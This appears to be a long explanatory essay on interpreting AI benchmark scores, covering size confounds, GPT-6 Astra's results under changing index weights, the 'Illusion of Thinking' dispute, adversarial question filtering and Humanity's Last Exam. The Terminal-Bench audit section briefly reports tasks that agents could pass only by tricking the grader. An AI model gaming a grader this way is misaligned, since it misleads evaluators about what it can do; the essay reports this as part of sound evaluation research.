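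The five invented models show how to control for size. Suppose each has twice as many weights as the one before. Maths scores then rise by exactly 10 points per doubling, so size explains them completely. Coding scores rise by an average of 8 points per doubling and planning scores by 4. After subtracting those trends, the correlation between coding and planning drops from 0.7 to 0.17, so almost all of the agreement between the two tests came from size.

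*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* makes a more sophisticated version of this adjustment with real scores from a public leaderboard. In its statistical model, a language model's size influences its abilities, and those abilities influence its scores, with some measurement error. This statistical model fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis, and the dominant general factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on tests left out of the analysis better than the method of Ruan and colleagues. The thesis concludes that the general factor was probably a proxy for size.

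Adjusting for model size shows that the factor adds little to what size already predicts, but it doesn't show how size improves the scores, so it can't rule out a general ability. Larger models could score higher because size gives them a general ability, and in that case subtracting the effect of size removes what the researcher was looking for.

Release date has a similar effect. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering models released over a long period tend to show higher correlations, because models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. One of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, while another covers only models released since December 2024.

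*AGC-Bench* controls for ability instead. Its analysis removed the variance that a measure of on-the-spot reasoning could predict, and the creativity factor still accounted for 76.8% of the remaining variance, down from 81.5%. So the creativity scores share something that this measure doesn't account for. It might be creativity, but it might also be the effects of model size or training data, which a single reasoning measure won't fully capture.

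Finally, tests can correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of small skills. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that this could explain correlations between human abilities, and *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) applies a similar argument to AI. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills of equal importance, and each test uses 50 of them at random. Two tests will share about 25 skills, which gives a correlation of about 0.5 without any general ability. Learning would also transfer, because practice that improved all 50 skills behind one test would improve about half of those behind the other. A system may therefore transfer much of what it learns without having a single general ability.

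### ARC scores and human preferences

Scores on some benchmarks seem to correlate much less. Dhar and colleagues argue that intelligence tests such as ARC-AGI are a poor guide to a model's usefulness. They plotted scores on two versions of ARC-AGI beside ratings from LMArena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. They concluded that a model with a higher ARC-AGI score does not necessarily have a higher LMArena rating.

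That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, since the same is true of any two tests that don't correlate perfectly. In the invented table, A scores higher than B at coding but lower at maths, although the two tests correlate at 0.8. The paper's main text uses charts but gives no correlation coefficient or statistical test, so readers can't tell whether the agreement is weak or moderate. If the charts include mostly models with similar abilities, or models that score near zero on one of the tests, some disagreement is inevitable.

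Even a well-measured low correlation could mean that ARC-AGI fails to measure general ability or that voters reward something else, such as a pleasant tone. The paper is better evidence that "doing well on benchmarks" is ambiguous than that ARC-AGI measures nothing useful.

### GPT-6 Astra on two indices

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, eight weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 62.7% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, while Sol had scored 7.8% with the same harness. On Epoch's index, Astra scored 169, the highest of any model and 8 points above Sol, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that lead is about seven months of progress.

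The evaluation company Artificial Analysis seemed to disagree. Both models scored 61 at launch on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several tests, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra improved on some tests but did worse on four others, covering professional work, banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

The tie lasted one day. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced some of the tests, saying it wanted harder tasks and more private questions, and it soon changed the index again. Each change reduced the weight of the four tests on which Astra had done worse.

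| Version of the index | Astra's lead over Sol | Combined weight of the four tests |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1, at launch | 0 points | 48% |
| 4.2, 4 September | 4 points | 30% |
| 4.3, by 9 September | 6 points | 25% |

On version 4.3, Artificial Analysis gave Astra 53 and Sol 47, tying Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 for first place. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows that version 5.0, introduced in October, left out all four tests. Astra now scores 57, but changes in its score between versions don't show whether the model itself changed. The new weights don't explain the whole shift in its lead, because the company also corrected its grading and replaced other tests.

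Two tests account for about two-thirds of Astra's 6-point lead on version 4.3. Astra scored 19.2 points higher than Sol on a test of completing tasks in a computer terminal, which has a weight of 10% and so adds 1.9 points to the index. On a knowledge test, its hallucination rate (how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one) fell from 92% to 51%. That rate has a weight of 5%, so the drop adds another 2.1 points.

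Epoch's result also depended on which tests were available. Pixel Magazine notes that Epoch had only one coding result for Astra at the time, from a run at a medium level of reasoning. Astra was strong in maths, knowledge and puzzles, so the missing coding tests could have made its lead look larger than it was.

If one ability determined every score, a model that had improved so much on unfamiliar games should not have scored worse on anything, except by chance. Astra's score drops suggest that at least some of its abilities can change independently. But they don't show that it failed to transfer its reasoning, since a drop can also come from a change in behavior. On the test of professional work, Artificial Analysis found that Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have done worse partly because it stopped sooner.

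### Unevenness within one job

Performance can also vary within a single occupation. For example, an AI bookkeeper might succeed 80% of the time at recording payments but only 30% of the time at tracing errors in the accounts.

Correlations across models may not show this gap. If the next model scored 85% and 35%, and the one after that 90% and 40%, the two scores would be perfectly correlated, but the gap would still be 50 points. Averaging each model's two scores would also hide it.

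The gap would be good evidence that the agents' bookkeeping ability is narrow, but weaker evidence about transfer, because both people and agents may find it harder to trace errors than to record payments.

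## Checking whether a failure lies in the model or in the test

An AI bookkeeper that scores 30% at tracing errors may be bad at the job, or the test may have left out some of the accounts it needed. The score alone can't distinguish these cases, so one has to rule out causes unrelated to the ability being tested before treating a failure as a capability gap.

### Six checks

Suppose a model scores zero on a test that asks it to plan delivery routes. The checks start with faults that would defeat any solver and end with what the model itself did wrong:

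1. Is the question solvable, and is the answer key right? No one can pass if the van has to be in two places at once. The best evidence is a solution, from a person or a program, that the grading software accepts.
2. Does the model receive what it needs? The file of addresses may have failed to load, or the instructions may not mention that a bridge is closed.
3. Can it give the answer in the space allowed? A route that takes 30,000 words to write out won't fit within a limit of 10,000.
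4. Does the harness discard its work? If the harness deletes old messages to save space, the model may lose its notes on which parcels it has delivered. (The harness has also affected scores on ARC-AGI-3.)
5. Does more effort, another prompt or a tool change the result? Testers can give the model longer to reason, reword the question or let it run code.
6. Did the failure occur at the step the test is about? A model that plans a perfect route and then misspells a street has failed, but not at planning. To find out, someone has to read the record up to the first mistake.

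Finding a fault in a test doesn't show that the model has the ability being tested. If a route-planning test never loaded the addresses, a score of zero is no evidence either way. Results need particular care when the model can use tools, because a tool can replace an ability as well as reveal it. A model that passes by calling a route-planning program has shown that it can use the program, but not that it can plan routes itself.

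### Competence and performance

Psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows or can do, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers comparing people with machines have neglected this distinction. He gives the example of babies, who drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but in experiments stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They know something about gravity, and may drop toys only because they can't control their hands well.

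Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons fairer, each based on experiments with image classifiers:

- Give machines human limits. Changes too small for people to see can make a classifier mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers designed changes to fool classifiers that viewed pictures through a simulated retina, people who saw the pictures briefly made the same mistake.
- Give people the machine's limits. Some classifiers label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". People who also had to choose from a fixed list of labels agreed with the classifiers more often than chance would predict.
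- Fit the task to each. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photo, but below a certain size their accuracy plunges. Classifiers showed no such plunge on patches chosen for people, but they did on patches chosen for classifiers.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, extend the distinction to language models. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. In their view, AI researchers readily use the distinction to question a model's successes but seldom use it to question its failures. They describe three kinds of obstacle that can hide a model's competence:

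- The test may demand an extra skill. Researchers can ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better English, or they can check which sentence it gives the higher probability. The second method often gives better results, because the model doesn't have to pass judgment on grammar.
- The model may have too little computation. One experimental model had to say what was too big in a sentence about putting glow sticks in jars. It preferred "jars" at first, but switched to the correct "glow sticks" when researchers allowed it more internal steps.
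- Another process inside the model may interfere. A small network learned a general method for a type of addition, but answers it had memorised earlier continued to cause mistakes.

Comparisons with people add another problem, because people often get instructions and practice while models get neither (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Millière and Rathkopf describe a case in which people had beaten models at handling clauses nested inside other clauses. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt to match the training people had received, the models did as well as people or better.

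### What makes an excuse testable

The qualification "under ideal conditions" could be used to excuse any failure. If a model's defenders can always say that conditions were not ideal, no result can count against it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) also asks whether it is fair to overlook people's slips when judging what they know but to count the slips of models. Anyone who thinks both deserve the same treatment has to apply the same limits on excuses to both.

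Millière and Rathkopf give two conditions for an obstacle to excuse a failure. It must actually lower performance, and it must be conceptually separate from the ability under test. Researchers can check the first condition by naming the obstacle in advance, removing it without giving away any of the reasoning, and testing again. If the score doesn't improve, the obstacle doesn't excuse the failure.

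Sometimes a failure can't be blamed on the test. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but this might be only because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it much more likely that he lacked the ability. Firestone draws a similar conclusion about an older type of image classifier that could not learn to tell whether two shapes were the same. Neither limited visual acuity nor the choice of labels could explain the failure. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best classifier was not significantly better than chance after a million.

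It is harder to decide whether the cause of a failure is separate from the ability being tested, because experiments can't settle that. Language models can work out that if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO becomes MNQ, but they do worse when the puzzle uses a shuffled alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models did badly without a tool. Giving models the positions would show whether counting caused the errors, but whether counting is part of reasoning by analogy depends on how one defines that ability.

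### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a paper by researchers at Apple, makes the best-known recent claim that models fail because they cannot reason generally. It uses four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Length of shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
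| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river; no actor may be with another's agent unless their own is present | 11 moves for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | Grows with the number of blocks |

"The Illusion of Thinking" tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, alongside versions that did not reason step by step. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move. The versions without reasoning did as well or better on small puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero.

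Two findings made the collapse look like a failure of reasoning. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models collapsed, the models began to write shorter reasoning, although most were far below their length limit. The models also collapsed at about the same point when they were given a method for solving the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models fail to develop generalisable reasoning beyond certain levels of complexity, and that current approaches may face fundamental barriers.

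Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Lawsen credits mostly to Claude Opus, made three main objections.

The first was about length. A Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, so a model with a 64,000-token limit cannot write out the solution for 13. This explains failures on the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues later dropped everything above 12 disks. But models were already failing at eight disks, which need only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen suggests that the models chose to stop early, since one wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues answer that the first error with eight disks typically came around move 40 of 255. An error at that point looks more like a mistake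 than a decision to save space.

Lawsen also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people. In the original test, these impossible puzzles were counted as failures by the models. The objection is decisive for those puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues now use at most five pairs. But most of the collapse had already happened at three pairs, which has a known solution.

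Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm result. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are probably in the training data. Both sides have a point, because writing the program shows that a model knows the method, while listing the moves shows that it can carry out the method without mistakes. Neither task is a good test of transfer, since the Tower of Hanoi is one of the most familiar puzzles in computing.

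### Follow-up experiments and newer models

A model could also fail on long lists because a small chance of error at each token adds up. If it gets each token right with probability p, it gets all T tokens right with probability p^T. At 99.99% accuracy per token, a 10,000-token answer is perfect only 37% of the time.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests this idea by keeping the number of disks at ten and varying how many opening moves the model has to list. The disks have shuffled labels, so a memorised solution won't work. Accuracy still collapsed as the list grew, in a pattern that matched small random errors adding up.

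A constant error rate per move doesn't fit Apple's results, though. Claude 3.7 was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. If "nearly perfect" means 95%, a constant rate would give 66% accuracy with eight disks, which take 255 moves, but the models were already collapsing at that size. The error rate must have risen as the puzzles or the lists of moves grew.

Shojaee and colleagues give another argument against random slips as the cause of the failures. They turned off random token selection in DeepSeek-R1, and it still collapsed at eight disks. With random selection on, it solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles. So random selection was not the main cause, but a model can also make errors in the computation before each token is chosen.

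Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether answer length explains the failures by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, so the length of a single answer can't be the whole explanation. But one wrong move anywhere still spoiled the attempt, so errors could accumulate as before. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks. They usually followed the rules but moved disks back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

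On solvable River Crossing puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled up to 100 pairs with a boat for four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work. This shows that a longer solution isn't necessarily harder to find. But Dellibarda Varela and colleagues go too far in concluding that Apple's River Crossing result depended on impossible puzzles. The models Apple tested also failed on the solvable puzzle with three pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was not one of those models.

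*LEAD* (2026) gives a model the best strategy for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping and asks for both the next move and the resulting position. A tester can then tell whether the model chose a bad move or chose a good one but recorded the pieces' positions incorrectly. Only a bad move would suggest that the model has a problem choosing what to do.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that MAKER, a system built on language models, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The whole system produced this result, so it doesn't show that a model could write out the list of moves by itself.

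*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested single models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles and still found a sharp collapse as solutions became longer. None of these studies covers models from the second half of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, so they can't show whether the collapse persists in the newest models.

The experiments support the claim that models from 2025 and early 2026 were unreliable at carrying out long procedures in text, even when they knew the procedure. This claim is narrower than Apple's. Such unreliability is a weakness, but a person who loses track during a 255-move puzzle hasn't shown that they can't reason about new problems.

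### An audit of unsolved Terminal-Bench tasks

The Apple dispute concerned four puzzles, so it can't show how often a benchmark's zeros are misleading. Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents on tasks in a computer terminal, offers a larger sample. In September 2026, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, examined the development records of its third version, which covered 639 scored tasks and 28,801 trials. No agent had honestly passed 125 of the tasks. The audit put each of these into the first category that applied:

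| Category | Rule | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Broken reference solution | The task author's own solution fails | 14 |
| Infrastructure failure | Technical faults cause at least half of the failed attempts | 8 |
| Passable only by cheating | Saved evidence shows a way to trick the grader | 4 |
| Unsolved, with a working solution | The author's solution passes every time anyone ran it | 78 |
| Not established | The records are insufficient to tell | 21 |

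26 tasks (21%) had an identified fault, and another 21 could be either faulty or hard. Agents got the same score on two of the tasks but failed in very different ways. On pipeline-tied-weights, all 18 attempts ended in technical failure before the agent had done any substantial work. On iron-codex, agents failed 33 times even though the author's solution worked, and the typical failed attempt used about 275,000 tokens.

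The 78 tasks that passed the audit may still be hard for the wrong reason. For 53 of them, the records contain only one run of the author's solution. A working solution also doesn't show where the agents failed, and some agents spent most of their time on setup instead of the intended problem. The labels involved judgment too, and a panel of automatic judges agreed with human labels on 41 of 53 disputed trials.

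The audit also covered 555 proposed tasks that were not included in the benchmark. The average pass rate was 17% for tasks rejected for vague instructions and 18% for tasks rejected as broken or unpredictable. A benchmark maker who selects tasks only for their low pass rates will therefore collect faulty tasks along with hard ones.

Lue Chee Lip and colleagues propose a further test, not yet run, that would give agents increasingly informative hints while keeping everything else the same. If a small hint reliably turned failure into success, the agent might have lacked only some context. Gick and Holyoak did something close to this with the fortress story. Their experiment shows that hints can mislead when the ability in question is noticing that an old solution applies, because even a small hint may remove the hardest step.

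### What one must assume to get from a score to an ability

A sound question is still only one question, and claims about ability cover much more. Freiesleben and Zezulka break such claims into smaller inferences, each with its own assumptions. Applied to the claim that models cannot plan, they look like this:

| Inference from low scores | What one must assume |
|---|---|
| Models would do badly on new questions of the same kind | The questions are independent of the models, a fair sample and numerous enough |
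| They would do badly on other planning tests | Results hold up across related questions and ways of scoring |
| They are bad at planning | The questions cover the essentials of planning, and the scoring reflects success at it |
| No model of this sort could do better | The models tested are varied and well trained enough to come close to the best possible, and had the information they needed |

Freiesleben and Zezulka developed the last row from a sociology competition in which 160 teams tried to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect, the best score on any outcome was 0.23. Every team's failure was only weak evidence that lives are inherently unpredictable, because the data covered just 4,242 families for 12,942 variables, and later interviews found influences that the survey had missed, such as one girl's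 strong support from people outside her immediate family. Apple's suggestion of fundamental barriers has the same weakness, since it rests on a handful of models that developers had built in broadly similar ways.

Claims about an ability such as reasoning also require a theory of what the ability is and how it relates to others. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that every score already assumes such a theory, usually without stating it. The simplest treats a score as true ability plus random error, so that mistakes average out over many questions. Jo and Wilson think this is reasonable for people but not for models, whose scores shift systematically with the conditions of the test:

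score = ability + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

Suppose a model can solve 70% of a set of problems, but an awkward answer format lowers its score by 20 points. It will score about 50% whether the test has a hundred questions or a million, because the format affects them all. Asking each question in several different ways would help more than adding questions.

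Another theory treats ability as a set of separate skills. Working out 3 + 4 − 1, for example, takes addition and subtraction. Someone with every skill a question requires answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip. Anyone else answers correctly with probability g, the chance of a lucky guess. If s is 0.1 and g is 0.2, a model with both skills succeeds 90% of the time, and a model that lacks either succeeds 20% of the time, so you can't tell from the low score which skill is missing.

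The list of skills a test requires is an assumption, and changing it can change the conclusion about why a model failed. Jo and Wilson analysed the same answers from seven small models in two ways. In the first analysis, weak social reasoning was the only possible explanation for poor film recommendations. The second also allowed for a lack of world knowledge, and its estimates of the models' social reasoning were markedly higher. Someone who blames a failure on a lack of transfer makes a similar assumption, and needs evidence that the model had every other skill the question requires.

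## Allowing for how a benchmark's questions were chosen

Many new benchmarks include questions chosen because models got them wrong, so low scores at launch are partly a result of that selection. The scores can therefore mislead even when the questions are sound and the models' mistakes come from bad reasoning.

The procedure is usually something like this:

1. Collect candidate questions with known answers.
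2. Run one or more current models on them.
3. Discard the questions that the models answer correctly.
4. Have people check the rest for mistakes.
5. Publish what remains, along with models' scores on it.

In adversarial filtering, researchers start with existing questions and keep the ones a model gets wrong. In adversarial data collection, people write new questions, see a model's answer to each one right away, and keep the ones it gets wrong.

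### How equal models can score 0% and 90%

Suppose a benchmark maker has 1,000 candidate questions and model A answers 900 of them correctly. The maker publishes only the 100 that A missed. If A gives the same answers again, it scores 0% on the benchmark, although it answered 90% of the candidate questions correctly.

Model B also answers 90% of the candidates. Its score on the benchmark depends on how many of A's errors it shares.

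| B's errors compared with A's | Errors in common | B on the 100 kept | B on the 900 discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| Half shared | 50 | 50% | 94% |
| Identical | 100 | 0% | 100% |

A weaker model can score higher than A on the benchmark. If model C correctly answers only 80% of the candidate questions and its errors are independent of A's, it will score about 80% there.

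Screening with several models makes the result depend less on any one model's quirks. If five models each answered 90% of the candidate questions correctly and their errors were independent, all five would miss only about one question in 100,000. Any sizeable set of questions that all five miss must therefore consist mostly of questions that are hard for models in general or flawed.

Faulty questions, like the broken tasks in the Terminal-Bench audit, also pass the screening. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 candidates have a wrong answer key. A will probably miss all 20, because the grader marks the right answer wrong. Those 20 questions are only 2% of the candidates but would make up 20% of the benchmark, so even a perfect model would score only 80%.

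### Separating chance errors from stable ones

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Suppose A always gets 850 of the candidates right, always gets 50 wrong, and gets the other 100 right half the time. On a typical run it answers 900 correctly. About 50 of the 100 questions it misses are ones it gets right half the time, so it answers about 25 of them correctly when it takes the finished benchmark. Its score rises from 0% to about 25%, although the model hasn't changed.

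The maker can remove most chance errors by running every question ten times and keeping only those that A always misses. A question that A answers correctly half the time has about a one in a thousand chance of being kept. But a question that A answers correctly 5% of the time has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰), so ten attempts can't reliably distinguish rare success from none. Repeated runs can also expose occasional failures behind a high score. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses them this way on elementary questions.

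### What filtering did to 18 models

These effects also appear in experiments. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four English-language datasets, using each of 18 models to identify questions that were too easy. Their filter, AFLite, uses a model to turn each question into a list of numbers, then trains many simple classifiers on random portions of the data. If enough classifiers can predict a question's answer from its numbers, the filter discards the question. It repeats this until few easy questions are left.

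In the MNLI dataset, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing would score about 33%. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After the questions were filtered using the strongest model, none of the models scored above 45%, even though their abilities had not changed.

The order of the models also changed, and it depended on which model had done the filtering. Nearly every model fell several places on the questions it had helped to select, and none rose. Some of the reordering may be noise, because the filtered scores on MNLI spanned only about ten points, so a few answers can move a model several places.

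Stronger filters also left more questions on which the human labellers had disagreed. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggest that filtering with a varied group of models might be less unfair to any one model, but it would not fix the disputed labels, since every filter they tried left a higher proportion of disputed questions.

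They found similar signs in ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool particular models. RoBERTa-Large, the target in two of the three rounds, scored markedly below chance on the questions from those rounds. A model that knew nothing would score at chance, so the low score reflects how people chose the questions. There are few such datasets to study, so the evidence here is weaker than for filtering. Dynabench, a platform introduced in 2021, made this way of collecting questions continuous, so people can keep writing new ones against newer models.

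### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, is probably the best-known benchmark built this way. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI created it because models were already scoring above 90% on popular tests (journal version: *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026).

In *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), up to six models, including OpenAI's o1, tried to answer each proposed question. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model failed. On multiple-choice questions, one model was allowed to succeed, since it might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, which yielded about 13,000 questions that got past the models, and human review cut these to 2,500. Over four-fifths of attempts therefore failed to beat the models, but this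 doesn't mean the models could answer four-fifths of all expert questions, because contributors could reword a question and try again.

o1, one of the models used to screen the questions, had the best score on the full set, 8.0%. Phan and colleagues say low scores are "partially by design". They attribute the scores above zero to chance differences between runs, and warn against reading much into small changes near zero.

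But selection against particular models can't fully explain the low scores. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini weren't used in the screening, yet both scored below 15% on the text-only questions. If their errors had been independent of the screening models' errors, such low scores would have meant that they were bad at expert questions of every kind. More likely, they shared many weaknesses with the screening models.

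Less than two years later, in November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed scores of 74.2% for that model, 67.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra. These models could use tools and o1 could not, so the rise from 8.0% to 74.2% overstates the improvement in the models themselves. Tools probably account for only a small part of the rise, though. A third-party copy of Anthropic's results for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. The improvement also appears in outside testing by Artificial Analysis, whose *Humanity's Last Exam* results list 55.5% for Claude Fable 5.

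The rise shows that the questions did not mark a lasting limit on language models, so it was wrong to take the 8% as evidence of one. Models outside the screening had also done badly at first, so most of the rise must come from better models and tools rather than from new models making different mistakes.

It is much less clear how the models improved. They may have learned more facts, become better at reasoning or been trained on similar questions, and many of the exam's questions have been public since 2025. One sample question asks for a translation of an inscription in Palmyrene, an ancient Aramaic script. A model that fails may simply not know the language, and one that later succeeds may have learned it without getting better at reasoning. Neither result is good evidence about transfer. Phan and colleagues say that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with definite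 answers, but would not by itself show general intelligence or an ability to do independent research.

A score of 100% is also not a realistic target. When experts rechecked a sample of the answers, Phan and colleagues estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4%. If the answer key were wrong in every disputed case, a perfect model would score about 85%, though the rechecking expert was probably wrong in some of those cases.

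The exam's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis runs it without tools in version 5 of its index, and lists 500 of the questions as reasoning and 500 as knowledge. *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026) reports a score of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. The model scored almost the same, 67.7%, on the original exam with tools, but the two scores are not directly comparable. Removing faulty questions tends to raise scores, while removing easy ones and taking away tools tends to lower them. The division into reasoning and knowledge is more useful for judging transfer, because an improvement only on the knowledge questions would be very little evidence either way.

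### Understating what models can do

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that researchers trying to avoid hype often describe models as less capable than they are. Adversarially collected tests are one of his main examples. If a model makes any errors, someone can in principle build a test on which it scores 0%. Similar models should also do very badly on that test, however capable they are.

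The same is true of people. Careful annotators sometimes disagree with the majority about what a sentence implies, so someone could collect those cases into a test on which a careful person would score 0%. That score wouldn't show that the person can't understand English.

Bowman found that papers often cite low scores on such tests without mentioning how the questions were chosen. For example, Talmor and colleagues (2020) cited ANLI results to support a claim that language models ignore negation. A collection of negation failures shows that a model sometimes mishandles negation, but not how often, because the collection leaves out the sentences the model understood.

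He also objects to attributing old models' failures to new ones. In 2017, Jia and Liang added distracting sentences to a reading test, and the best system they studied scored 39 out of 100 on one version. A 2019 model scored 69 on the same version, but later papers still cited the original result as evidence about current systems. Bowman points out that developers try to preserve each generation's successes and fix its failures, so an old failure is a worse guide to new models than an old success.

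His remedy is for anyone who reports a failure to state:

- what kind of model failed
- whether it is much less capable than the best current models
- whether the test was set up to trick that model or one like it.

Bowman calls absolute scores on adversarially collected tests meaningless as measures of capability. This is right for the model used to select the questions but too strong for later models, since the rise in scores on Humanity's Last Exam is informative even if its cause is uncertain. The effort needed to find the failures is also informative. A model that people can make fail on every second try is less reliable than one they can make fail once in a thousand tries, even if both score 0% on the resulting tests.

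### Why filter at all

Filtering a benchmark down to the questions that models get wrong helps developers find weaknesses. If a model answers 99% of 10,000 questions correctly, a developer who wants to improve it needs to study the 100 it missed. Filtering also saves money and makes some comparisons easier, because two models that score 99.0% and 99.5% on a large set may have very different scores on its hardest questions. Phang and colleagues still consider adversarial tests a viable way to make harder benchmarks, as long as the questions fairly reflect the ability being tested and the model used to select them isn't also used to measure their difficulty.

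Filtering is most informative when people find the surviving questions easy and every model fails them, including models that weren't used in the screening. High human scores make a wrong answer key unlikely and rule out missing expert knowledge as the explanation. So people must be able to do something that these models can't, at least under the conditions of the test. The result doesn't show how common such questions are, but anyone who claims that models already match people at everything would have to explain it. This is one reason why Humanity's First Exam and ARC-AGI both use tasks that people can solve.

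But choosing questions that people answered correctly can itself create a gap between people and models. Suppose a person and a model each answer 90% of 1,000 questions correctly and make independent errors. The person will be right and the model wrong on about 90 questions, and the reverse will happen on another 90. On a benchmark made only from the first 90, the person would score 100% and the model 0%, even though they did equally well on the full set. Testing new people and new models on those questions would show that the selection created the gap, because both groups would score about 90% if their errors were also independent.

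### What a designer should publish

Readers can allow for selection if the benchmark's designer publishes:

- the number of candidate questions, and how many each stage of selection removed
- the models used for screening, with their versions, settings, number of attempts and the rule for keeping a question
- how often each screening model answered each question correctly over repeated runs
- separate scores for models that took no part in the screening
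- scores from people who did not help to select the questions, and how often experts dispute the answers
- a random sample of the discarded questions.

Designers seldom have a reason to show off the questions they threw away, but the last item is what allows a numerical correction. If the designer kept a fraction f of the candidates, a model's score on the whole pool is

overall score = f × (score on kept questions) + (1 − f) × (score on discarded questions)

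In the earlier example, f is 0.1. The model that shared half of A's errors scores 50% on the kept questions and 94.4% on the discarded ones, so its overall score is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 94.4%, or 90%. A random sample of a few hundred discarded questions would be enough to estimate the score on all of them. The correction estimates performance only on the candidate questions, so if their writers were already trying to write questions that models would fail, the overall score will still underestimate performance on ordinary questions.

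## Testing models on altered and elementary problems

Testers can avoid some of these selection problems by taking questions that a model already answers correctly, changing them while keeping their logic, and comparing the model's scores on the two versions. The altered questions closely resemble the originals, so the comparison tests near transfer, and it is fair to expect that of a general system.

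### What each kind of change tests

Suppose a model can solve this problem: Priya fills 6 boxes with 4 jars each, then gives away 5 jars. How many jars does she have left? The answer is 19. Testers could change the problem in several ways, but changing a problem to reverse its usual answer works only with a well-known riddle.

| Change | Example | What a fall in score suggests | What else could explain it |
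|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Priya's jars become Tomas's candles | The model memorised the wording | Chance, if there are few questions |
| Numbers | 7 boxes of 8 jars | The model memorised the answer | Larger numbers make the sums harder |
| Irrelevant fact | Three jars have blue lids | The model uses every number it sees | The fact might reasonably seem relevant |
| Convention | Count in base 9, so the answer is 21 | The model's method works only under the usual convention | The new task is harder, or the model misunderstood the rule |
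| Usual answer reversed | "Which is heavier, a pound of bricks or two pounds of feathers?" | The model recalled the familiar riddle, in which the weights are equal | The model took the change for a typing error |

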